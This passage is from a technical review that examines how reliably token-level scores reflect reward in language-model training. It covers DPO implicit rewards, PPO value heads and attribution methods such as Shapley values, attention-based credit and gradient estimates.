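Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong preference. The new response gains if its vector is closer to the preferred response's vector than to the rejected one's. Because these vectors tend to encode meaning, a response can gain from training on another that makes the same point in different words.

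For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially if each would be a likely choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

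The case of one-token responses shows why. The formula then simplifies to

Δr(a) ≈ ηgβ² · h(x′) · h(x) · ( 1[a = a⁺] − 1[a = a⁻] − π(a⁺) + π(a⁻) )

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the preferred and rejected tokens, π gives their current probabilities after the new prompt, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model can answer a question with one of four words, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". With these invented probabilities, the last factor is:

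| Answer | Probability | Last factor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 50% | +0.7 |
| No (rejected) | 20% | −1.3 |
| Sure | 20% | −0.3 |
| Nope | 10% | −0.3 |

"Sure" loses reward even though it means the same as "Yes", because raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of the alternatives. "Sure" loses exactly as much as "Nope", so the model doesn't learn from this pair to prefer either of them to the other.

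Razin and colleagues prove that if the internal vectors are fixed and all training responses are one token long, an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that did not appear in training, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if its internal vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

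Real training also changes the internal vectors, so Razin and colleagues tested whether the prediction still holds in a controlled experiment. They asked four small models whether they agreed with various statements, and wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is much worse than chance, so training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

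The experiment used only eight training responses, so a model could easily rely on their wording. Larger experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
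| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrases and French or Spanish translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (math) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (math) | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (math) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models failed most clearly in mathematics. Their accuracy fell from 97.2% to near chance on another benchmark's math problems, while the explicit models stayed almost perfect. Razin and colleagues treat the switch between benchmarks as a change in wording within the same subject, but the benchmarks may differ in other ways.

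The effect of rewording is less clear for general chat. The implicit models lost 4.4 points under paraphrasing and translation, while the explicit models lost 8.7. The implicit models remained behind, but they had already been 10.6 points behind on ordinary held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues explain that 10.6-point gap in the same way, since held-out responses also use different words from the training responses. Their explanation is plausible, but the chat results alone don't establish it, because the implicit models lost less than the explicit models when responses were reworded.

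Implicit models also matched or beat explicit ones in several settings. The two tied on held-out math, and implicit models were 9.9 points ahead when models trained on chat judged math and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for further study. Implicit models must rely on more than exact words, because a model that relied only on those would probably do badly on an unfamiliar subject.

In another experiment, the prompt described a network of points and the response listed the points in some order. A response was correct if it was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but they couldn't generate any. A language model can therefore learn to judge answers that it can't write. This is evidence against a general form of Chen and colleagues'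 first explanation, that writing and judging interfere with each other, but it doesn't test their claim about single tokens.

Razin and colleagues also trained implicit models without a reference policy, and explicit models that used the vectors of all tokens in the response. Neither change explained the difference in accuracy. The reference policy may still produce outliers among token scores, as Chen and colleagues suspect, but it doesn't seem to be why implicit models generalize differently.

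### From whole responses to single tokens

Razin and colleagues report accuracy only for complete responses, but their results also matter for token scores, because a response's total implicit reward is the sum of its token scores. If the total ranks a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement that people would prefer, some of the token scores must be misleading, though the total doesn't show which ones. A correct ranking doesn't show that the token scores are right either, since their errors can cancel.

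We can learn more about single tokens from the theory than from the experiments. In the formula for the implicit model, the terms for each token of the new response add up to the change in that token's implicit reward. A token's score therefore depends on whether the same token, or a likely substitute for it, appeared in similar contexts in the training responses. This holds exactly only for small steps with fixed internal vectors, but it gives a reason to expect DPO to penalize particular words more than the claims they express.

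Word-dependent scores can still be useful. In arithmetic, a wrong number is a wrong word, so a model that lowers the probability of "13" after "4 × 3 =" has found the error. The salary example also changed a few conspicuous words. A harder test would express the same false claim in several ways, such as "250k", "a quarter of a million" and "over five times what I asked for", and add up the scores over each phrase, because the claim is spread across its words. If every version were penalized, the scores would be tracking more than vocabulary.

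### Do the scores settle during training?

Zhao and colleagues measured how much implicit rewards change during one standard DPO run. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples with β = 0.1 and scored 200 fixed examples at 15 evenly spaced checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their implicit rewards.

The rank correlation with the final checkpoint rose during training, but the sets of highest-ranked tokens changed a lot. Only 56% of the top fifth of tokens early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 20%. In a 500-token response, an overlap of 56% means that 44 of the 100 highest-ranked tokens drop out. (The weights that Zhao and colleagues' own method learns, discussed earlier, changed even more.)

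The rising correlation is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. The final checkpoint correlates perfectly with itself, so the curve has to end at 1. Late checkpoints will also resemble the final one if the learning rate has fallen so low that the model barely changes, as it does under the schedule Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments. They also ranked the scores by absolute value, so a token could go from a large positive score to a large negative one and keep its rank.

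Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large scores on line breaks are noise from early training rather than a permanent flaw. Their correlation can't establish that, because scores could settle at large values for line breaks just as they could for numbers. A direct test would track the scores of line breaks and known errors across checkpoints.

They did find that the scores fluctuate most where the reference policy has high entropy, meaning that many different tokens could plausibly come next. The rank correlation between this entropy and the variance of a token's implicit reward over the second half of training was 0.86. A large implicit reward at a high-entropy position is therefore more likely to be a passing fluctuation. The relationship was weaker among tokens with large rewards, so entropy isn't a simple way to correct the scores that readers care about most.

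### Changing the seed, β or the reference policy

Stability across separate training runs is a harder test, which the experiments described here don't quite provide. Razin and colleagues used three random seeds and found only small differences in accuracy on whole responses. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar token scores, as the two-token example showed, so a test of stability would have to compare scores for the same tokens across runs. Some agreement would come from the shared reference policy, since the same surprising tokens have room for large scores in each run. The test would therefore need to measure how much agreement remains among tokens with similar surprisal.

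Liu and colleagues varied β. As it fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of pairs that the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked correctly rose only from 71.8% to 76.6%, while the log ratios of some tokens became far more extreme. For a second model, Tulu 2 7B, accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 77.8%. Whole-response accuracy is therefore not very sensitive to β, but the averages by vocabulary item don't show whether the same positions in a response would still rank highest. (Changing β only when calculating the scores of a finished model multiplies them all by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.)

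The effect of changing the reference policy for a finished model can be written exactly:

new score = old score + β log [ π_old ref(yₜ | sₜ) / π_new ref(yₜ | sₜ) ]

The extra term doesn't depend on the DPO-trained model. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of opening with "Sure" from 1% to 20%, and DPO left it there. "Sure" scores zero against the fine-tuned model but +0.30 (at β = 0.1) against the model before fine-tuning, even though DPO didn't change its probability. An auditor who picks the wrong reference policy will mistake the effects of earlier training for preferences learned through DPO.

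Liu and colleagues also varied the reference policy used in training. Before DPO, Tulu 2 scored 8.50 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare answers. After DPO, it scored 10.46 with its own starting version as the reference and 11.17 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens, so many tokens of one have no counterpart in the other and the usual token-by-token ratio isn't defined. DPO still worked because its loss uses only the probabilities of whole responses.

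## Do value heads track the chance of success from token to token?

A value head's output has a clearer meaning than any other token-level score. Developers train it at every token to predict the final reward, so its ideal output is the expected final reward given the response so far. Real value heads fall well short of this. In tests against rollouts, they can separate promising responses from hopeless ones, but they often miss where the chance of success rises or falls within a response.

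### A target at every token

In PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses, each response receives a final reward R, and the value head trains on the results before the next batch. The loss is the squared difference between the value head's output v(sₜ) and R, averaged over the tokens. Every token in a response has the same target, so a single response can't show where its expected reward changed. The value head has to learn that from many responses that begin similarly and end differently. Squared error is lowest when a prediction equals the average of its targets, and *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average is the value V(s). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the probability that the policy will succeed from that point.

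A standard reward model's outputs on unfinished text have no such target. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the reward model also stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas the value head keeps learning to predict the reward under the current policy. A value head therefore has a correct prediction at every token, but that prediction changes as the policy does. If the policy learns to correct its own mistakes, a previously accurate value head will penalize those mistakes too heavily until it catches up.

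In an early test of every-token training, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) compared a verifier that predicts success after each token of a math solution with one that predicts only at the end. The every-token verifier had a harder, noisier task and learned more slowly at first, but it ended up better and was still improving when the other showed signs of overfitting. The researchers suggest that it had to evaluate the reasoning throughout and couldn't just memorize final answers. They tested how well the verifiers chose between finished solutions, so the results don't show that the predictions at earlier tokens were accurate.

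### From values to advantages

PPO converts values into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

δₜ = rₜ + γ v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero until the last token, and the value after the last token counts as zero. The discount γ is usually 1 for language models. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily later changes in value count toward the current token.

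With λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in value when that token is added. With λ = 1, all the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is R − v(sₜ). For λ between 0 and 1, later changes in value also count, but their weight shrinks with distance. At λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%.

The invented response "4 × 3 = 13, total 18" shows the difference. It fails, so R = 0.

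| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| 13 | 0.91 | 0.15 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| total | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

At λ = 1, the harmless "4" gets nearly the same penalty as the mistake, but this evens out over many responses. If 90% of responses that start with "4" succeed, each success gives the token +0.10, which offsets the penalties from the failures and makes its average advantage zero. "13" averages −0.76, because 85% of the responses that contain it fail.

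*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) found that λ = 1 worked best for training on math, and several later studies also use it. For reading the scores of a single response, the change in value is a better choice than the λ = 1 advantage. That change still matters for training at λ = 1 because it equals the difference between the advantages of neighboring tokens.

### How a small error hides a token's effect

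Suppose a value head is typically off by 0.05, and a token raises the true chance of success by 0.01. If the errors before and after the token are independent, the typical error of the difference is

√( 0.05² + 0.05² ) ≈ 0.07

This is seven times the true change. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the difference has the right sign only 56% of the time.

Grouping tokens into steps helps, because the change over a step depends only on the outputs at its two ends. If 20 tokens each add 0.01, the step adds 0.20 while the typical error is still 0.07, so the sign is almost always right. But if each token is equally likely to add or subtract 0.01, the step's typical change is only 0.045, which is still smaller than the error.

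Neighboring errors are rarely independent, since the two texts differ by a single token. If the head overrates the whole solution by 0.05, both outputs contain that error and it disappears from the difference. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2(1 − ρ)):

| Correlation of errors | Error of the difference | Right sign for a change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
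| 0 | 0.071 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 92% |

The errors cancel less over a long step, because the texts at its two ends have less in common. They also fail to cancel when smooth outputs miss a sharp change in the chance of success, which is where accuracy matters most. For example, if a token raises the true value from 0.5 to 0.9 and the head outputs 0.5 both times, the error goes from 0 to −0.4.

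### An early comparison with rollouts

In the 2024 VinePPO paper, Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of math problems. They compared the value heads' outputs with estimates from 256 continuations sampled at each reasoning step. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the larger model's value head was biased, often giving high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones. The share of its outputs within 0.05 of those estimates started low and rose to 65%.

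The value head did worse at comparing alternatives. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate (20%) for most of training. Its errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the head can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

The value head had scored well on the usual check, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in value that the head accounts for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. But much of this variation may be between problems rather than between steps in the same solution. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the steps within each solution move the value up or down by 0.1. A head that outputs the problem's average at every step would explain 94% of the variance without distinguishing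 any step in a solution from another.

VinePPO replaces the value head with rollouts. It samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step, averages their rewards, and gives every token in a step the same advantage. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates fell within 0.05 of an estimate from 256 rollouts. Most of those must have been easy cases, because when the true value is 0.5, the closest averages nine rollouts can give are 0.44 and 0.56.

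Training with rollouts gave higher test accuracy than PPO for both models on both datasets. On MATH, the 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, even though each step took up to five times as long. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.8 times fewer steps and about a third less time. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better value estimates, but VinePPO also computes the advantage as the change in value over one step, while their PPO runs used R − v(sₜ).

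The rollout scores aren't always easy to interpret either. In a solution that correctly adds two fractions, one step scored −0.3 and the next +0.4, but Kazemnejad and colleagues saw nothing especially wrong or insightful in either step. If these scores came from nine rollouts per point, noise in the one estimate used to compute both scores could explain them.

### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues described a related failure they called "value flattening", in which the true value changes sharply within a response while the value head's output barely moves. ("Critic" is another word for the value model.) They trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on math problems and examined 64 responses at 19 evenly spaced points each. From each point they sampled 128 continuations, then added more, up to 256, until the 95% confidence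 interval was no wider than 4 percentage points either way.

The rollout estimates often rose or fell steeply between neighboring points. Most changes in the head's output were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. As training continued, the head got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its outputs varied less within each response.

Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first comes from using one final reward as the target for every position. If v̄ is the head's average output over a response of T tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

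(1/T) Σₜ ( v(sₜ) − R )² = ( v̄ − R )² + (1/T) Σₜ ( v(sₜ) − v̄ )²

The last term is the variance of the outputs, so on any single response the loss penalizes variation.

Over all responses, though, the true values still have a lower average loss than flat outputs. Suppose a solution starts with a value of 0.5, and its first step is equally likely to take it to 0.9 or 0.1. On a response that takes the good step and succeeds, the true values of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average loss of 0.13, while a flat 0.7 has a loss of only 0.09. But the head's first output can't depend on which step will follow. Over all responses, the best flat output is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the true values. With enough data, training therefore favors the true values. In practice, almost every long unfinished response appears only once in training, with one outcome, so the pressure toward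 flatness may not average out.

The second cause is that neighboring states are nearly identical. At the output layer, the training signal from each position is

2 ( v(sₜ) − R ) hₜ

where hₜ is the network's internal vector. Neighboring tokens have similar vectors and the same target, so they push the weights in similar directions. Li and colleagues measured this and found that the similarity declined with the distance between tokens. A thousand positions therefore supply far fewer than a thousand independent lessons, and the repeated updates can make nearby outputs more alike.

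They also found flattening in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The true value of each square is known exactly. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training setup, the head's outputs became smoother and less accurate. Each square in a larger grid probably gets less training, so undertraining could explain part of the result.

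To address this, they apply the loss at only a few positions, which are 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus one near the end of long responses. Compared with standard PPO, this reduced the squared error against rollouts by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. Because the value head was trained at those positions, the reductions are little evidence of its accuracy at the tokens in between. Training at so few positions also makes the value head more like a standard reward model, where the loss isn't applied to most outputs.

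Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. Training on 16 or 64 positions removed most of the benefit, and choosing the three positions at random gave only 36.6%. The variance explanation does not easily account for the random-position result, because the number of positions was still three. Wide spacing, or reliable coverage of the end of the response, may matter more than the number of positions.

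### Predicting the direction of change

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested an easier question, whether the value head's output at least moves in the same direction as the chance of success. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and tested five checkpoints, using 512 responses at each. To estimate the chance of success, they sampled 128 continuations from nine points per response. They then checked how often the estimate and the head's output changed in the same direction. Agreement fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last.

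In one response, the chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when the model wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, but the head's output rose by about 4 points. This example was hand-picked. The overall count gives a 99-point drop the same weight as a 1-point drop, and many of the small changes are sampling noise, which pulls any head's agreement toward 50%.

Their method, TPPO, builds each value from a running total. For a policy that either succeeds or fails, Bayes' rule gives

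logit V(sₜ₊₁) − logit V(sₜ) = log [ P(yₜ | sₜ, success) / P(yₜ | sₜ, failure) ]

where logit V is log[V/(1 − V)]. A token raises the chance of success if it is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones. In the earlier two-token example, the policy chooses A half the time, and A opens 80% of successes and 20% of failures. The ratio is 4, which raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 and the value from 50% to 80%.

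TPPO's value model outputs an increment for each token, adds up the increments so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns only from final outcomes. The equation describes the true values, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the learned increments are right.

The cleanest comparison is between kinds of value head trained on the same fixed policy. The table shows how often each head's value moved in the same direction as the rollout estimate, first for all nonzero changes in the estimate and then for changes larger than one standard error.

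| Value head | All nonzero changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

TPPO is slightly better. During full training the gap widened to between 4 and 7 points, mainly because the standard head got worse.

Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of 15 to 20 points, in how often the sign of the advantage R − v(sₜ) matches a version calculated from rollouts. This probably has little to do with tracking value. When R is 0 or 1 and the value lies between them, R alone determines the sign. The main exception is a point where all 128 continuations end the same way as the original response. The rollout advantage is then exactly zero, and almost any output counts as a mismatch. The policy trained with standard PPO seems to have reached more of these settled points,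 since fewer of its rollout estimates changed from one point to the next. The difference between the two methods in that respect closely follows the reported gain:

| Training step | TPPO's gain in advantage signs | TPPO's extra share of nonzero changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

### Better levels, better rankings

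Many developers have stopped using value heads. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods without one now dominate. Other researchers are trying to repair value heads.

The value head in *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, gives each a probability, and outputs the average. On 7,680 unfinished solutions to competition problems, with 256 rollouts from each, its Brier score, a measure of squared error for probabilities, was 19.4% lower than the standard head's. Its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 18.4% lower. It improved most on solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed, whose chances the standard head overestimated.

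Good calibration doesn't rule out flattening, since a head that always output the problem's average success rate would also be perfectly calibrated.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the standard design is part of the problem. A value head must judge an unfinished solution in a single pass through the network, although a good judgment may require working through the math. They trained heads on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were no more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. In one test, the mean squared error was 0.067, so a typical output was off by about 0.26. That is five times the error in the noise example, though some of it comes from the rollout labels.

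Their alternative is a language model that reasons in words before giving a value. It lowered the typical error only to 0.23 on familiar problems but was clearly better at choosing the best of several next segments:

| Candidates | Chance | Value head | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Estimating a policy's chance of success takes more than skill at math. Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, without special training, to make these estimates. Its typical error was 0.40, or 0.36 when the prompt described the policy's size and average success rate. A strong model can detect a wrong step without being able to predict whether a weaker model will recover from it.

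Two other repairs change the weighting of the training data and the head's inputs. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) finds that prompts with highly variable rewards can dominate the head's updates, so it gives those prompts less weight. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps predictions within the range of possible rewards and can give the value model a reference answer that isn't given to the policy. The true value depends only on the text and the policy, so the reference answer doesn't change it, but it can make a mistake easier to recognize. The benefit varied by task, and overfitting could cancel it when data were scarce.

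None of these repairs yet gives reliable scores for single tokens. The reasoning model of Shan and colleagues rates whole segments on a scale from 0 to 10, so the smallest possible change in its score is 0.1, ten times the effect of the token in the noise example.

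## Do attribution methods show which tokens moved the reward?

Unlike value heads, attribution methods divide up a reward that is already known, so they should be judged by how faithfully they reflect the reward model. But tokens often affect a score jointly, and there is more than one correct way to divide a joint effect. Four recent methods for training language models divide it differently, and the evidence for them comes mostly from training results.

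### Two words, three answers

Suppose someone asks whether a bridge can carry a truck, and a reward model gives these scores to four possible responses:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "safe" | 1 |
| "not safe" | −1 |

Three standard calculations divide the −1 for "not safe" differently:

| Method | "not" | "safe" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference | 0 | −1 | −1 |
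| Deletion | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Prefix differences measure how the score changes as each word is added in order. "Not" leaves the score at 0 and "safe" then lowers it to −1, so "not" gets 0 and "safe" gets −1. Deletion removes one word at a time from the finished response. Without "not" the score would be 1, so "not" gets −2, and without "safe" it would be 0, so "safe" gets −1. Shapley values average each word's effect over both orders in which the words could be added. "Not" changes the score by 0 if added first and by −2 if added second, so it gets −1. "Safe" changes it by +1 if added first and by −1 if added second, so it gets 0.

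None of these results is simply wrong. They differ because of the interaction, which is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present:

r(not safe) − r(not) − r(safe) + r(empty) = −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2

Alone, "not" is worth 0 and "safe" is worth 1, but together they are worth −1, which is 2 less than the sum of their separate values. Prefix differences assign this −2 to the later word, and Shapley values assign half to each. Deletion assigns the full −2 to each word, so its scores add up to −3. The reward model's outputs don't determine which division is right. Deletion shows which single cut would raise the reward most, but a training algorithm that needs the credits to add up to the reward can't use its scores as they are.

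### Shapley values over tokens or spans

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values as training rewards. They divide a response into N units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, and give unit i the credit

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other units. v(S) is the reward model's score when empty spaces replace every unit outside S. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in S come before unit i. The formula therefore gives the average effect on the score of adding unit i to a partly blank response.

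Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy four conditions: the credits add up to the total, units that contribute equally get equal credit, a unit that never changes the score gets none, and the credits for the sum of two scores are the sums of the separate credits. A user doesn't have to accept these conditions. In the bridge example, the equal-credit condition splits the −2 in half, but someone could reasonably argue that "not" should get all of it because it reverses "safe". That would give −2 to "not" and +1 to "safe".

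The exact calculation is also impractical for most responses. A 53-token summary, the length used in one experiment, has about 9 quadrillion subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore group the units with a grammatical parser and compute Owen values, which average only over orders in which the members of a group arrive together. The number of reward-model calls then grows with the square of N, but the credits depend partly on how the parser groups the words. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The phrase version gives a phrase's whole credit to its last token, so a zero on an earlier token doesn't mean the token had no effect.

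Odd text is a bigger problem for Shapley values than for simple deletion, because the Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every number of visible units. In a 20-token response, half the weight falls on comparisons in which at most nine of the other 19 tokens are visible. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes partial text gets meaningful scores. They write that v(S) should ideally be the expected reward when the policy fills the gaps, which would produce fluent text but also make the credits depend on the policy.

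They also define the score of an empty response as 0. If the reward model actually gives a blank response a score of b, the formula adds b/N to every unit's credit. With b = −30 and 15 units, each unit would lose 2 points for a reason unrelated to its content.

### Attention weights

A much cheaper method takes the division from inside the network. In each attention layer, every position gathers information from other positions through a weighted sum

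z = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is a vector computed at position i, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights that the last layer uses at the final position, where the model produces its score. They average the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads, rescale them to add up to one over the response, and give each token

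αᵢ · r(x, y)

They call this attention-based credit (ABC). It costs almost nothing, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

The weights show how much the final position drew on each position in the last layer. This isn't the same as influence on the score, which also depends on what the vectors contain. If w is the direction that raises the score, token i contributes roughly αᵢ (w · vᵢ). Invented numbers for "not safe." show how far the two can diverge:

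| Token | Attention weight αᵢ | w · vᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.1 | −6 | −0.6 |
| safe | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| . | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

ABC would give 60% of the reward to the period, which contributes nothing. Even the last column is a simplification, because it ignores any processing after the attention step and the direct path that carries the final position's earlier vector forward.

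A large attention weight on a period can also reflect the whole sentence rather than the period itself, because the vector at that position can contain a summary of the sentence by the last layer. Cao and colleagues show a movie review in which ABC puts much of the credit on the final period and almost none on important earlier words. Their own method gives +4.0 to "moving" and +2.2 to "powerful", and negative scores to parts of "disturbing to sit through". This is one example, chosen to favor their method, but it is consistent with this problem with attention weights.

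ABC gives every token's credit the same sign as the whole reward, because attention weights are positive. Chan and colleagues concede that this treats the good and bad parts of a response alike, but argue that it matters less when a response is mixed, because its reward is then close to zero. Their argument is plausible for their movie-review experiment, where the reward is a classifier's log-odds that the review is positive, so zero means even odds. But a Bradley-Terry reward model has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 2 to all four scores in the bridge example would turn the ABC credits for "not safe" from negative to positive.

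### Gradients toward a blank token

The gradient method of Wu and colleagues quickly estimates deletion scores, with a blank token in place of the deleted one. It avoids running the reward model separately for every token, but the estimates can be far off.

A gradient describes only what happens when an embedding starts to move, and replacement moves it all the way. Suppose x is the position of the first embedding in "not safe" on a line from the blank (x = 0) to "not" (x = 1), and the reward model's score is

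1 − 2f(x), with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1

The score is 1 with the blank and −1 with "not", so exact replacement always gives "not" a score of −2. The gradient estimate is −2 times the slope of f at x = 1, which depends on the path in between:

| f(x) | Exact replacement | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x | −2 | −2 |
| x² | −2 | −4 |
| x(2 − x) | −2 | 0 |

The three reward models' scores match on the real text and on the text with the blank. They differ only at embeddings in between, which correspond to no token. Yet one model's gradient is twice as large as it should be, and another's shows no effect from "not".

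The choice of blank matters too. Wu and colleagues tried four, and a math model's average accuracy after training ranged from 50.3% with the end-of-response marker to 53.8% with the padding token. They suggest that the end marker carries its own signal, because a reward model judges complete responses. The all-zero vector and the average embedding fell in between, perhaps because neither is a real token. No replacement is completely neutral, so a deletion score always compares the token with a particular alternative, such as "not" with padding or "not" with "very".

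In training, the method divides the step scores of a process reward model and uses only the size of each influence. If a step has reward Rₛ and token i has estimated influence Iᵢ, the token receives

Rₛ + η wᵢ Rₛ, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

and the sum runs over the tokens in the step. Suppose a step scores −0.5, a correct number in it has an influence of +0.3, a wrong number has −0.3, and the other tokens have none. With η at its usual 0.5, both numbers receive −0.625 and every other token receives −0.5. The raw influences distinguish the helpful token from the harmful one, but the training rewards don't. Wu and colleagues tried a version that kept the signs, and it trained a slightly worse model.

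### Gradients along a training update

Hu and colleagues also use the reward model's gradient, but their method, DATC, estimates what would happen if training made a token more likely. This effect depends on the policy's alternatives to that token as well as on the reward model.

At each position, the policy gives every candidate token b a probability p(b). The inner product of the reward gradient and the candidate's embedding gives a linear estimate of its reward, up to a constant. Subtracting the policy's average estimate leaves C(b), which is positive for candidates that look better than average. If the policy actually wrote token a, its credit is

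dₜ = (1/σ) [ p(a) C(a) − Σ_b p(b)² C(b) ]

where σ is a measure of how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt. A positive dₜ means that raising the probability of the written token should raise the reward. The second term is there because making one token more likely makes the others less likely.

The formula is easier to interpret when there are only two candidates. If p is the probability of the written token and Δ is its estimated reward minus the other's, the credit simplifies to

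dₜ = 2p(1 − p)² Δ / σ

With the same difference in reward, Δ/σ = 1, the credit varies greatly with the policy's confidence:

| Probability of the written token | Credit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 |
| 33% | 0.296 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 99% | 0.0002 |

If the policy gave "not" a 99% probability, DATC would assign the token almost no credit, even though deleting it would change the score by 2 points. This makes sense for training, since a small update can barely change the probability of such a token. But low credit doesn't show that the token had little effect on the reward.

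DATC then turns the credits into weights:

wₜ = T · softmax( A dₜ / τ )

Here T is the number of tokens, A is the advantage of the whole response and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. The softmax makes all the weights positive, and they average 1. In the main experiments they stay between 0.25 and 4. Each token's training signal is A times its weight, so the signal has the same sign for every token in a response, as in ABC. End markers, spaces and most line breaks get a fixed weight of 1, so we can't tell from the weights whether the reward model relies on those tokens.

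The method needs one backward pass through the reward model per response and a calculation over the whole vocabulary. It increased total GPU time by 5.7–9.1% compared with ordinary GRPO. The policy and the reward model must also use the same tokenizer.

### What did the developers test?

Chan and colleagues mainly compare training runs, as do Cao and colleagues, who add the movie-review example. Wu and colleagues judge ways of building the reward by the trained model's accuracy, but they don't check the gradient estimates against exact replacement. That check would be practical on a sample of responses, even if it is too slow for training.

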